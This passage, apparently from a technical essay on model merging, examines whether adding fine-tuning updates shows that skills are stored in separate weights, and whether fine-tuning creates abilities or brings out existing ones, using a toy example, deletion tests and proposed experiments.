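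In Qwen3-8B, the best weighted sum of the two separate updates reproduced only 37% of the joint update's squared length. The missing part alone gave zero accuracy on the secret words. Gradually adding it back to the weighted sum raised accuracy almost linearly to the joint oracle's score. The ability thus depends on both parts together, so it doesn't appear to be a separate, removable component.

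The 37% is harder to interpret because two joint training runs with different random seeds might also reproduce only part of each other's updates. Comparing such runs would show how much of the missing part is specific to joint training.

### From updates that add to skills stored separately

If two experts keep their skills when someone adds their updates, it is natural to infer that they stored them in different places. A network with two weights shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose both weights are 0 in the base model, and the outputs for the two tasks are

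$$f_A=w_1+w_2,\qquad f_B=w_1-w_2 .$$

Let the updates be $\tau_A=(1,1)$ and $\tau_B=(1,-1)$. Expert A then has $f_A=2$, and expert B has $f_B=2$. Adding the updates gives $(2,0)$, which still produces 2 for both tasks, even though each skill uses both weights and the changes to the second weight cancel. This works because each update moves the weights only in a direction that does not affect the other task's output.

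One could still call these skills separate because they use different directions, but this is a weaker claim than saying each skill has its own weights. It also depends on which inputs one tests, since a direction that doesn't matter for digits may matter for traffic signs.

Separate weights do not guarantee a good merge either. The eight image experts had completely separate weights and still lost half of their gain when merged. The sparse updates from reinforcement learning also sometimes merged badly, despite few conflicting changes. Successful addition is therefore evidence of what a network's outputs are sensitive to, and only indirectly of where it stores a skill.

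Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of separation by training expert B to change many of the weights in expert A's mask, but only in combinations that leave A's outputs unchanged. If many such combinations exist, and A keeps its skill after the merge, the skill does not require exclusive use of those weights. If almost every change to the masked weights harms A, the skill is tied to them.

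### Storing a skill or bringing it out

Fine-tuning may also bring out an ability that the base model already had. In that case, the update could be small and simple even if the ability is complex, and a mask would locate the weights that activate the ability rather than the weights that implement it.

Yu and colleagues infer from another deletion test that the knowledge was already in the base model and that fine-tuning only unlocked it. In this test, they deleted 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves, rather than some of the changes made by fine-tuning. A maths model's score on GSM8K fell from 64.2% to 0.4%.

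The test shows that the expert needs most of the base model's weights, but it doesn't establish where the maths skill came from, because a newly learned skill would need those weights too. The weights are much larger than the changes made by fine-tuning, so deleting weights adds far more noise than deleting changes, enough to break the network whatever the skill's origin.

Better support comes from the PopQA experiments, in which corrections survived merging more often when the base model was already close to the right answer. The masks from He and colleagues also selected the highest proportion of weights in the normalisation layers, which have relatively few weights and rescale features the network has already computed. Adjusting those weights could make an existing ability easier to use. But fine-tuning can also store new material, since the GPT-2 copies memorised particular news articles.

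A direct test would compare experts trained on invented facts, which the base model could not know, with experts trained on tasks that the base model can do with a carefully written prompt but not with a plain one. The two groups would need updates of similar length and equal confidence in their answers, because both affect how well a skill survives merging.

If updates are redundant because they bring out abilities the model already had, updates that teach invented facts should tolerate less deletion, need larger masks and fade faster in merges. If both kinds of update behave alike, redundancy is a general feature of how fine-tuning changes weights and is weak evidence of where an ability came from.
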